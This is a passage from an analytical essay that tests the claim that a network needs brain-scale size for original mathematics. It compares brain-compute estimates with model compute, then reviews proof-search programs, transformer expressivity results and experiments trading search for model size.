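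Neither set of reasons is strong, because neuroscientists still don't know which details matter. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But by 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of computing power was not the main obstacle. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates ranging from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules.

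### Estimates from vision, energy and wiring

What Carlsmith calls the functional method takes an artificial system that does the job of a small part of the brain and scales up its computation to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec applied this method to the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer could detect edges and motion as the retina does with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, energy use or number of cells, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Scaling up from artificial networks that predict the retina's signals gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, although these networks may use more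 computation than necessary.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate assumes that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions gave him results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls his inputs "very made-up", and the agreement with the mechanistic range is weak evidence that the range isn't far too low.

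The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer using 8-bit numbers and the same power could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ with present designs for multiplication. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than this, though it could, because a brain need not work like ordinary computer arithmetic, and in theory a machine can do long calculations while erasing very few bits.

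The brain's computing power can also be estimated from its communication, since calculations are useless if their results can't reach where they are needed. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike that crosses a synapse as a signal along one link of a network, and estimated that the brain handles between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ of these a second. The supercomputers it examined had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link used per second. At that ratio, the brain would be worth 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single graphics chip, a V100, and thought the chip's was at least as good, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and gave them little weight.

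Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Hardware that fast already existed in 2020, when Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A V100 GPU, which cost around $10,000, reached about 10¹⁴. Neither could do everything that a person can, and Carlsmith stressed that the right software might be very hard to create.

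### An estimate a million times higher

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making large models run on cheaper hardware, arrived at a very different number. In a blog post, Dettmers (2015) put the brain at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and called even this a lower bound. He argued that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network that looks for the same patterns in every part of an image. His evidence was that dendrites produce small spikes of their own, which he compared to steps in such a network. The estimate is the product of these numbers:

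8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 firings per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 branches × 5 time steps)

The estimate assumes a firing rate of 200 spikes a second, which by Lennie's figures would take over a hundred times as much energy as the brain has. The estimate also multiplies synapses by branches, as if the program needed a separate calculation for every pairing. Each synapse sits on only one branch, so it should be enough to process the 10,000 synapses and then combine the results on 250 branches, which takes 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million. With this change and a rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the estimate falls to between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range.

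If the brain really performed 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would also be about as energy-efficient as physics allows for a machine that does ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. But a 1998 study that Carlsmith cites found that synapses and nerve cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy.

Dettmers attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, but accepts that the cortex carries out almost all of the brain's important functions. If he is right about the cerebellum, the Chinese woman born without one lacked nearly all of a normal brain's computing power, yet her difficulties were fairly mild.

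He calls the figure a lower bound because it leaves out many biological processes, including protein signalling inside cells, the switching on and off of genes as neurons work, and the activity of glia. He may well be right that these affect how people think. But many could act slowly, and a process that changes a neuron's behaviour over minutes or hours needs far fewer updates than one that works in milliseconds.

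Dettmers has a better argument than his arithmetic. Brains consume a lot of calories, so evolution should have removed any waste. He thinks it "rather arrogant" to expect to match the brain with much less computing power when people don't know how it learns. He also objects that no failure could disprove the promise of better algorithms, which people can prove only by building the system. LeCun's usual reply to this kind of argument is that aeroplanes fly without the complicated details of a bird's wing. Dettmers grants that engineers needn't copy everything, but asks how they know where to stop simplifying.

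Evolution favours efficient brains, but only within biological constraints. A brain has to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and run on slow, unreliable parts, and evolution can only modify existing brains, not redesign them from scratch. It also had very little time to adapt the brain to advanced mathematics, which people have practised for only a few thousand years. Evolution may therefore have made the brain close to optimal at controlling a hand or reading a face but left it inefficient at proving theorems.

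In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers shifted his emphasis to the physical limits of computer hardware. He argued that calculation on a chip now takes few resources, but moving data to where the calculation happens still takes many, and that graphics chips have almost stopped improving. If he is right, companies will soon find it very costly to train much larger models, which would limit how much they can improve models by adding parameters. But that wouldn't show that a model of the present size is too small for original mathematics.

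### How many operations a model uses

The model's side of the comparison needs less guesswork. Suppose a model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, slightly more than was usual among the open-weight models that Li tested, and writes 100 tokens a second. At two operations per active parameter, that makes:

2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The result equals the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and is a hundredth of his central figure. If his central figure is right, the brain does about a hundred times as much computation per second as one running copy of the model. A company can make up the difference without adding parameters by running a hundred copies, or by running one copy a hundred times as long.

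Over a whole lifetime of learning, the comparison usually comes out the other way. Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs some 6 × 10²³ operations by the age of twenty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. These are outside estimates too, but their errors are small next to the uncertainty about the brain:

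| Estimate for the brain | Operations in 20 years | GPT-4's training compared with this | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (Carlsmith, low end) | 6 × 10²¹ | 3,200 times | 79,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith, central) | 6 × 10²³ | 32 times | 790 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (Carlsmith, high end) | 6 × 10²⁵ | a third | 8 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Dettmers, rounded) | 6 × 10²⁹ | 1/32,000 | 1/1,300 |

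Training Grok 4 took more operations than a human brain performs in twenty years, even at the top of Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain. Training GPT-4 also took more over most of that range. Only an estimate close to Dettmers's would give the brain far more operations than these training runs.

A large amount of training compute doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, so training GPT-3 took 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half of what a brain does in twenty years on Carlsmith's central estimate, yet GPT-3 couldn't reliably multiply two-digit numbers. A defender of the size argument could say that GPT-3 had enough computation but too few connections. It's equally possible that GPT-3 learned less from each operation than a child does, or that it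 was trained on the wrong material.

Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a model starts from random numbers, so one could also argue that some of evolution's work should count as the brain's training. Counting all of it would make any existing model's training look negligible. But most of that work went into producing worms, fish and other animals that didn't need mathematics, and nobody knows what fraction of it a designer would have to repeat. The table compares only what a model and a person do after they start learning, not all the work needed to produce either one from scratch.

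### Why the two counts disagree

At 100 tokens a second, a model uses each active parameter 100 times a second, while a typical synapse carries a spike once a second or less. The brain has 2,000 to 20,000 times as many synapses as the model in the example has active parameters. But the brain's synapses carry a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second, which is only 2 to 200 times the model's total of about 5 × 10¹² parameter uses a second.

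The gap is smaller if the comparison includes idle parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, the average parameter would be used about three times a second. That is still 3 to 30 times as often as a typical synapse, rather than 100 to 1,000 times.

Training widens the difference, because the same parameters process all the training text. GPT-3 used each of its parameters on 300 billion tokens. A synapse that carries 0.1 to 1 spikes a second carries between 60 million and 600 million spikes over twenty years. Each of GPT-3's parameters was therefore used at least 500 times as often during training as a synapse is in twenty years. At 100 tokens a second, the training would have taken 95 years, but thousands of chips processed different pieces of text at the same time, each with a copy of the parameters or a share of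 them. So a model with a few hundred billion parameters can receive about as much computation as a young adult's brain, even though the brain has hundreds of times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

Brains can't do this, because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on signals. A brain therefore doesn't have to move that data around, but one synapse can't serve two trains of thought in different places at once. A chip usually has to fetch parameters from a separate memory. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model in the example has to move 49 gigabytes for every token, or nearly 5 terabytes a second. Companies answer many users at once so that each parameter a chip fetches can serve dozens of conversations. Dettmers points out that a chip with enormous FLOP/s is useless if its memory can't supply data fast enough. Carlsmith likewise warns that a computer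 with enough FLOP/s for a brain's work might still lack the memory for it.

Using a parameter more often adds calculation but no storage. A model can apply the same weight to a thousand inputs, while a brain with a thousand times as many synapses can hold a thousand different weights for each one in the model. If original mathematics depends on having a very large number of separate facts and associations available at once, the brain's extra connections still give it an advantage. If it depends mainly on working through a long chain of steps, a model may make up for fewer connections by using them faster.

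### What is enough and what is necessary

Carlsmith illustrates the limits of his method with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the only other bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough. You don't know how many fewer would do, because you have seen only one bridge and don't know the most efficient way to build one.

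Supporters of the fourth premise mistakenly treat the number of synapses in the human brain as the minimum for original research. This is like assuming that a new bridge needs at least 100,000 bricks because an old one used that many.

There is no clear answer to how many bricks a steel bridge is "equivalent" to, because the number needed to carry the same traffic differs from the number needed to build the same shape. Carlsmith applies this to the brain. A computer may need far fewer operations to produce the same results as a brain than to produce them in the same way. Much of the disagreement between high and low estimates comes from people having different tasks in mind. A mathematician who wants a proof doesn't need to simulate a brain's dendrites in detail, which is a task for neuroscience.

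Christiano raised a possible exception: he expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain would use roughly the minimum computation necessary. Carlsmith didn't investigate the idea. Mathematics seems an unlikely candidate, since evolution had so little time to adapt the brain to it and scans show only some regions becoming more active when mathematicians think about it. But nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the computation needed to find theorems, so the possibility remains open.

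A more practical defence of the size argument is that a small system capable of research might exist without anyone being able to find it. Training improves a network step by step, and a large network may offer many more routes to a good solution. In the comparison with bridges, a skilled engineer might need only 20,000 bricks, while a beginner working by trial and error might need 200,000. Carlsmith lists such limits on what people can find as a separate matter and doesn't estimate them. This version of the argument could be true, but it depends on how training works, so the evidence has to come from trained networks rather than from the brain.

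### From the brain's speed to a model's size

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to convert brain FLOP/s into a model size. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central figure and raised it tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, on the assumption that an artificial system would be somewhat less efficient than a brain. She then estimated the system's parameter count from the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks. At 10 to 100 FLOP/s per parameter, it would have between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ parameters. She also assumed that the number of training examples a network needs grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a network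 with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

The last ingredient was the horizon, the time a system must act before anyone can tell whether it has done well. Predicting a word gives an answer almost at once, while a research project may take months. The cost of training is then:

training compute = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s needs 10¹⁵ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If each lasts a day, training takes nearly 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra didn't know how long each example would need to last, so she divided most of the weight in her forecast among several lengths. She gave another 5% to a scenario in which training takes only about as much computation as a human childhood, and 10% to one in which it takes as much as all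 the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Cotra's central estimate has about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but it isn't independent support for the size argument because it comes from her assumption about how often a network uses each parameter. At 100 tokens a second, today's models perform about 200 FLOP/s for each active parameter, so a model that matched Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 5 trillion active parameters. At 10 tokens a second, it would need 50 trillion. The answer therefore depends on how fast a company runs its model, and facts about the brain don't determine which speed to choose.

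Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and artificial systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. He compared the approach to predicting human-level AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. He also recalled that Moravec had reasoned the same way in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, the necessary computation depends mostly on algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, and a good enough discovery could reduce it enormously. He expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra did.

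Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* later that month. He accepted that the method couldn't pinpoint a date and defended it as a way of setting loose bounds. He thought it would be surprising if people still couldn't build transformative AI once they could afford as much computation as Cotra estimated, but that they might well manage with less. Cotra had also allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed would halve every two or three years. That answers only part of Yudkowsky's criticism, because steadily improving known methods is different from finding a new one.

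Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether such a bound is useful for forecasting, but neither treated the brain as a minimum. If Karnofsky is right, success would be unsurprising at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ parameters, which doesn't rule out a new theorem from a model with a few trillion. If Yudkowsky is right, the number of synapses has no bearing on how large a network must be to do mathematics.

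## What size limits in principle, and what search and longer reasoning can replace

A program a few pages long can find every theorem that has a proof if it has unlimited time. This refutes the strongest version of the size argument, which says that no network smaller than the brain can ever do original mathematics. A defensible version has to be about how much work a system needs to find a proof and how it picks out the theorems that anyone would want.

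### A program that lists every theorem

A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. Mathematicians could in principle write nearly all their proofs in one such system, ZFC set theory. Checking such a proof takes no insight. Raph Levien wrote a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, in about 350 lines of Python.

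A slightly longer program can find proofs too:

1. Write down the next string of symbols, starting with the shortest.
2. Check whether it is a valid proof.
3. If it is, print its last line, which is the theorem.
4. Go back to step 1.

A program can generate every finite string in turn, check whether each one is a valid proof, and print the theorem if it is. Every proof is a finite string, so the program reaches each one eventually. It would print Fermat's Last Theorem and theorems that nobody has thought of yet.

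The wait would be impractically long. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and most interesting proofs are much longer. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ strings a second since the Big Bang would still be working on strings of 21 symbols. Almost all of its output would also be worthless, such as 0 = 0 and variations on it, and nothing would mark the rare theorem that a mathematician would care about.

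### Chaitin's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin discovered a limit on proof that depends on the length of a description. Let K(s) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string s. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Chaitin proved that for every consistent formal system of the usual kind there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(s) > L for any particular string s, even though K(s) > L is true of all but finitely many strings.

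For the proof, suppose the system could prove, for some string s, that K(s) > 1,000,000. Then a program could list the system's theorems until it reaches the first one of this form, and print the string in that theorem. If the axioms and the listing procedure take 20,000 bits, the whole program takes about 20,020, since the number one million needs only 20 bits. This program would print a string that, according to the theorem, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the system never proves any such statement.

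Having a short description doesn't by itself limit a small network to proving simple theorems. Logicians, including Torkel Franzén, have objected to Chaitin's comparison of information to weight, which suggests that ten pounds of axioms could never yield a twenty-pound theorem. ZFC easily proves s = s for a random string s of a billion digits, and that statement contains far more information than the axioms do. But ZFC can't prove that the string has no short description.

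The axioms also set the limit, L, so it is the same for a mathematician and a network that both work in ZFC, and extra synapses don't raise it. One could instead treat everything a network or a brain would ever assert as a separate formal system. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to describe, while the strengths of a brain's synapses would take at least 4.7 × 10¹⁴ by Bartol and colleagues' measurement. Chaitin's theorem would apply to both systems if they were consistent. The brain's longer description might give it an advantage only with claims that particular strings, trillions of bits long, have no shorter description, and mathematicians don't spend their time on such claims.

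The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Lucas and Penrose held that a person can see that this statement is true, and so can do something the system can't. The usual reply is that the person knows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, which the system can prove as well. To know that the statement is true, the person would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician.

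Whether or not the argument works, it applies equally to machines with nine parameters and machines with 10³⁰. Anyone who accepts it should expect extra parameters not to help, which is the opposite of what the size argument implies. It also doesn't rule out new theorems, since a machine that cannot prove some truths can still prove infinitely many others.

### Two programs with no learned parameters

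Real theorem provers avoid most of the strings that blind listing would try. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw designed one of the first, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. It worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

The program works backwards from the statement it has to prove. It first tries to derive the statement from an axiom or earlier theorem by substitution. For example, one axiom is that "p or p" implies p. Replacing p with "not p" turns this into the statement that "not p or not p" implies "not p". Because *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not p or q", this means that if p implies "not p", then "not p" is true, which is the first theorem in chapter 2. If substitution fails, the program looks for an earlier theorem by which some other statement would imply the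 goal, and then tries to prove that statement. It can also link two implications into a chain.

Newell and Simon first tested the program by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students act as its parts. It ran on a computer in August 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) that it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. For a later theorem, it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's.

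The version of the Logic Theorist that people acted out had only about 300 instructions. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes how David Moews repaired it and ran it on a computer, probably for the first time. One original routine looped forever because it tried to replace a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. The repaired program proved 40 of the chapter's 52 theorems, although it stopped opening new subproblems after about 50 attempts at substitution. It could use every earlier theorem in the chapter, including those it had failed to prove. All 52 theorems were already known, so the result is evidence of how small a program can prove theorems, but not that such a program can produce new ones.

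EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, did answer an open question. In 1933 Edward Huntington had shown that three equations are enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms in a sum don't matter. The third, in which + can stand for "or" and n for "not", is

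n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation would do in its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Neither man could prove this, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it too.

*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes the two halves of the proof. In the early 1980s, Steve Winker showed that the conjecture would follow if Robbins's equations guaranteed two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that no such pair exists, then derived new equations by replacing equals with equals, discarding any that grew too long. It reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor, using about 30 megabytes of memory.

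People also contributed to the result. Winker proved his half by hand, using ideas from earlier computer searches. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's account of making many runs, watching the output and adjusting the search settings each time. But McCune didn't know the proof before EQP found it.

The theorem answered a question that had been open for about sixty years, but it hasn't changed mathematics much. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. Defenders of the size argument can fairly object that EQP isn't a network and that the problem suited it unusually well, since the whole question fits into a few short equations. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, needed concepts that mathematicians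 took generations to develop. Still, EQP had no learned parameters, so people's failure to answer a question doesn't mean that answering it requires anything like the brain's capacity.

### How the cost of search depends on the quality of guesses

Suppose a proof has 30 steps, and a system gets each step right with probability p. If a verifier checks only complete proofs, the system must get all 30 steps right in one attempt, which happens with probability p³⁰, so it needs 1/p³⁰ attempts on average. If the verifier checks each step as it is written and the system can retry that step alone, it needs on average 1/p tries per step, or 30/p in total.

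| Chance of a right step | Whole attempts, checked at the end | Step attempts, checked one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,070,000,000 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 44,000 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 30 |

The model from the previous section uses 49 billion parameters for each token and writes 100 tokens a second. If each step takes 100 tokens, a billion whole attempts would require about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training GPT-3 did. They would take one copy of the model a thousand years, while sixty attempts at single steps would take it a minute.

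Size plausibly matters a great deal here, because small improvements in each guess multiply over a long proof. If a larger model has a 0.9 chance of getting each step right and a smaller one has a 0.5 chance, the larger model needs about 45 million times fewer attempts at a whole 30-step proof. A modest difference between two models can therefore look like a difference in kind. But better training could raise the chance of a right step just as well, and a verifier that picked out right steps would remove most of the difference.

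No such verifier exists for most mathematics. A proof checker can tell whether a step is valid, meaning that it follows from what came before, but not whether it leads toward a proof of the theorem. From x = y, one can validly derive x + 1 = y + 1, then x + 2 = y + 2, and so on forever. If there are ten valid steps at each point and only one leads to the proof, the checker will accept all ten, and a blind search for a 30-step proof will have 10³⁰ possible routes.

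Learned guidance addresses this problem. A network can narrow the options by estimating which valid steps look promising, or how close an unfinished proof is to the goal. If it leaves three plausible steps at each point, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ routes. If it leaves an average of 1.5, there are about 190,000, and with 1.2 there are about 240. Several neural systems that have found new results combine this kind of guidance with a search and a verifier.

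A good intermediate result also saves a lot of work. If a system with p = 0.5 has a statement to aim for halfway through the 30-step proof, and can check each half separately, it needs about 65,000 half-length attempts instead of a billion full ones. Winker's condition was such an intermediate result for EQP. But somebody has to think of the halfway statement, and that may be the most original part of a proof.

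Without a reliable verifier, extra attempts soon stop helping. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had Llama 3 models try problems from two mathematics sets up to 10,000 times each. The models got at least one correct answer to more than 95% of the problems. But the usual ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most common one or using a network to score them, stopped getting more accurate after a few hundred attempts.

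Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a proof from a language model can't give proper mathematical justification, even if a person or program has checked it. The debate about computer proofs goes back to the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem by using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that many traditional proofs also rely on people having calculated correctly. Tymoczko's objection barely applies to EQP's proof, which has about 15 steps. Tanswell and Berg are concerned with how we can trust a language model, and their concern would apply just as much to one with more parameters than the brain has synapses.

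### What a fixed network gains by writing out its steps

Besides trying many proofs, a language model can reason for longer by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, a person can follow a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps by noting its position after each swap. A transformer can do the same in its chain of thought, but if it has to answer at once, it must process the entire list in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

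Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which kinds of problem a transformer can solve as the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the problem, n:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still only problems that need very little memory |
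| About n | Any problem like the cups, in which a machine with a fixed number of states reads a list once |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

These results concern the best possible settings of the parameters, and they rest on several assumptions. The results about what transformers can't do rely on unproved conjectures that nearly all computer scientists believe, such as that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem in P. The results about what they can do assume that the number of digits in the model's numbers grows in proportion to log n as the text gets longer. They idealise attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, by assuming that it gives equal weight to the chosen tokens and none to the rest. They also require small changes to the standard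 design.

Later work has removed some of these assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists a 2026 result showing that a transformer with softmax attention, the kind real models use, can simulate any Turing machine if it can generate unlimited intermediate tokens. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the general method, each new token records one step of the calculation, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

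In the proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal, the model's numbers still need more digits for longer problems. Li and Wang (2025) avoided this in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* by proving that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters, each with a fixed number of digits, can simulate any Turing machine if its context window (the stretch of text it can refer to) is long enough. The window's length has to be proportional to the number of tape cells the calculation uses as memory, regardless of how many steps it takes. The chain of thought has to be proportional to the number of cells times the number of steps.

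Li and Wang point out that such a transformer could, in principle, run a universal search procedure that Leonid Levin invented in 1973. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side, gives more time to the shorter ones, and checks whatever they produce. It can find proofs within a constant factor of the time the best possible program would take. But the constant is enormous, since a program 1,000 bits long gets roughly one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time. So the fixed transformer has the same problem as the program that lists every theorem.

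*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a single fixed transformer with limited precision can't even do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. The two results seem compatible because Li and Wang adjust how the model encodes token positions as its window grows, while keeping its other parameters the same. *Position* (2026) argues that much depends on the software that manages the model's text. It describes Dale Schuurmans's 2023 argument that a fixed language model becomes a universal computer when it can read and write an external memory. Similarly, a mathematician can't keep a million-step calculation in mind but can do one with enough paper.

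All these proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. The transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) can compute anything computable if it gets the right prompt, but its parameters, all 0, ½, 1, 2 or 3, were chosen by hand. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to the behaviour of trained models. Even where a model has learned to reason step by step, a chain of n³ tokens can take far too much computation. The theory does establish that a fixed number of parameters puts no fixed limit on how long a chain of reasoning can be.

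### How much size a longer search can replace

Experiments give a rough idea of how much search makes up for a smaller or less trained network. Andy Jones made an early measurement in 2021 with Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained networks of different sizes to guide a search through possible moves, and varied how many positions the search could examine. To reach the same strength of play, a player with ten times as much training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute during the game. This held until the search examined only a single position. Hex has a perfect verifier, since the rules determine who has won, so it is closer to formal proof than to most other reasoning.

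Charlie Snell and colleagues did a similar comparison with language models in 2024. They gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models competition math problems and let it either revise its answers or produce many and have another network score the steps. They compared this with a model about 14 times as large that answered without extra attempts, with the same total compute for training and inference. On easy and medium problems, the smaller model often did better, unless it had to answer so many questions that inference used most of the compute. On the hardest problems, extra attempts helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute.

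In 2025, Runze Liu and colleagues reported a more extreme result. They chose the search method to suit each model and the difficulty of the problem. With up to 512 attempts per question, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters slightly outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the harder AIME, an American school competition, the 1-billion model scored lower than the 405-billion model, but a 3-billion model scored higher.

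The larger of these models had 405 times as many parameters as the smaller, which is within the range of estimates for how many synapses a brain has per parameter of GPT-5.5. But this result doesn't show that a few hundred attempts can make up for the difference in size between a model and a brain. The small models had help from separate networks that scored their steps. Those networks had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so even the smallest was larger than the 1-billion-parameter model. The problems also had short numerical answers and known solutions. Nobody has measured how far extra attempts can replace parameters on research problems, where there may be only one success to count.

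### What size does limit

Size limits how much a model can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model can hold 450 megabytes, far too little for the mathematical literature. Like a mathematician, a model can look up a theorem in a library, but only if something prompts it to look. Many proofs depend on noticing that a result from a distant field applies, and a model that has stored no trace of that result is less likely to make that connection.

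Size also affects the quality of each guess, partly because a larger network can store more patterns and do more calculation before it outputs a token. Search can't always make up for worse guesses. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the key idea, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly find it. If the chance is one in a trillion, even a million attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. This would explain why extra attempts helped so little on the hardest problems in Snell and colleagues' study.

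The number of parameters needed for a useful chance of a good guess would differ from problem to problem, and would fall as training improves. Open-weight models of a given size have already become much better at reasoning. There is no reason to expect the chance to jump from negligible to useful at 10¹⁴ parameters, or any other particular number.

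## New mathematical results from small networks

EQP answered an open question with no learned parameters, but it wasn't a neural network. Since 2021, researchers have obtained new results with small neural networks, some with a few tens of thousands of parameters. Usually the network guides a search and a program scores the output. Even a network with a hundred million parameters has one parameter for every million synapses in the brain, so these results test the claim that no network smaller than the brain can do original mathematics.

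### Building a counterexample edge by edge

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. Many conjectures about graphs hold that some quantity never falls below a certain value, and a single graph that goes below it disproves the conjecture. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, trained a small network to build such graphs. He demonstrated the method on a conjecture from AutoGraphiX, a program that proposes relations between properties of graphs. For every connected graph with n vertices, where n is at least 3, it claims that

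λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

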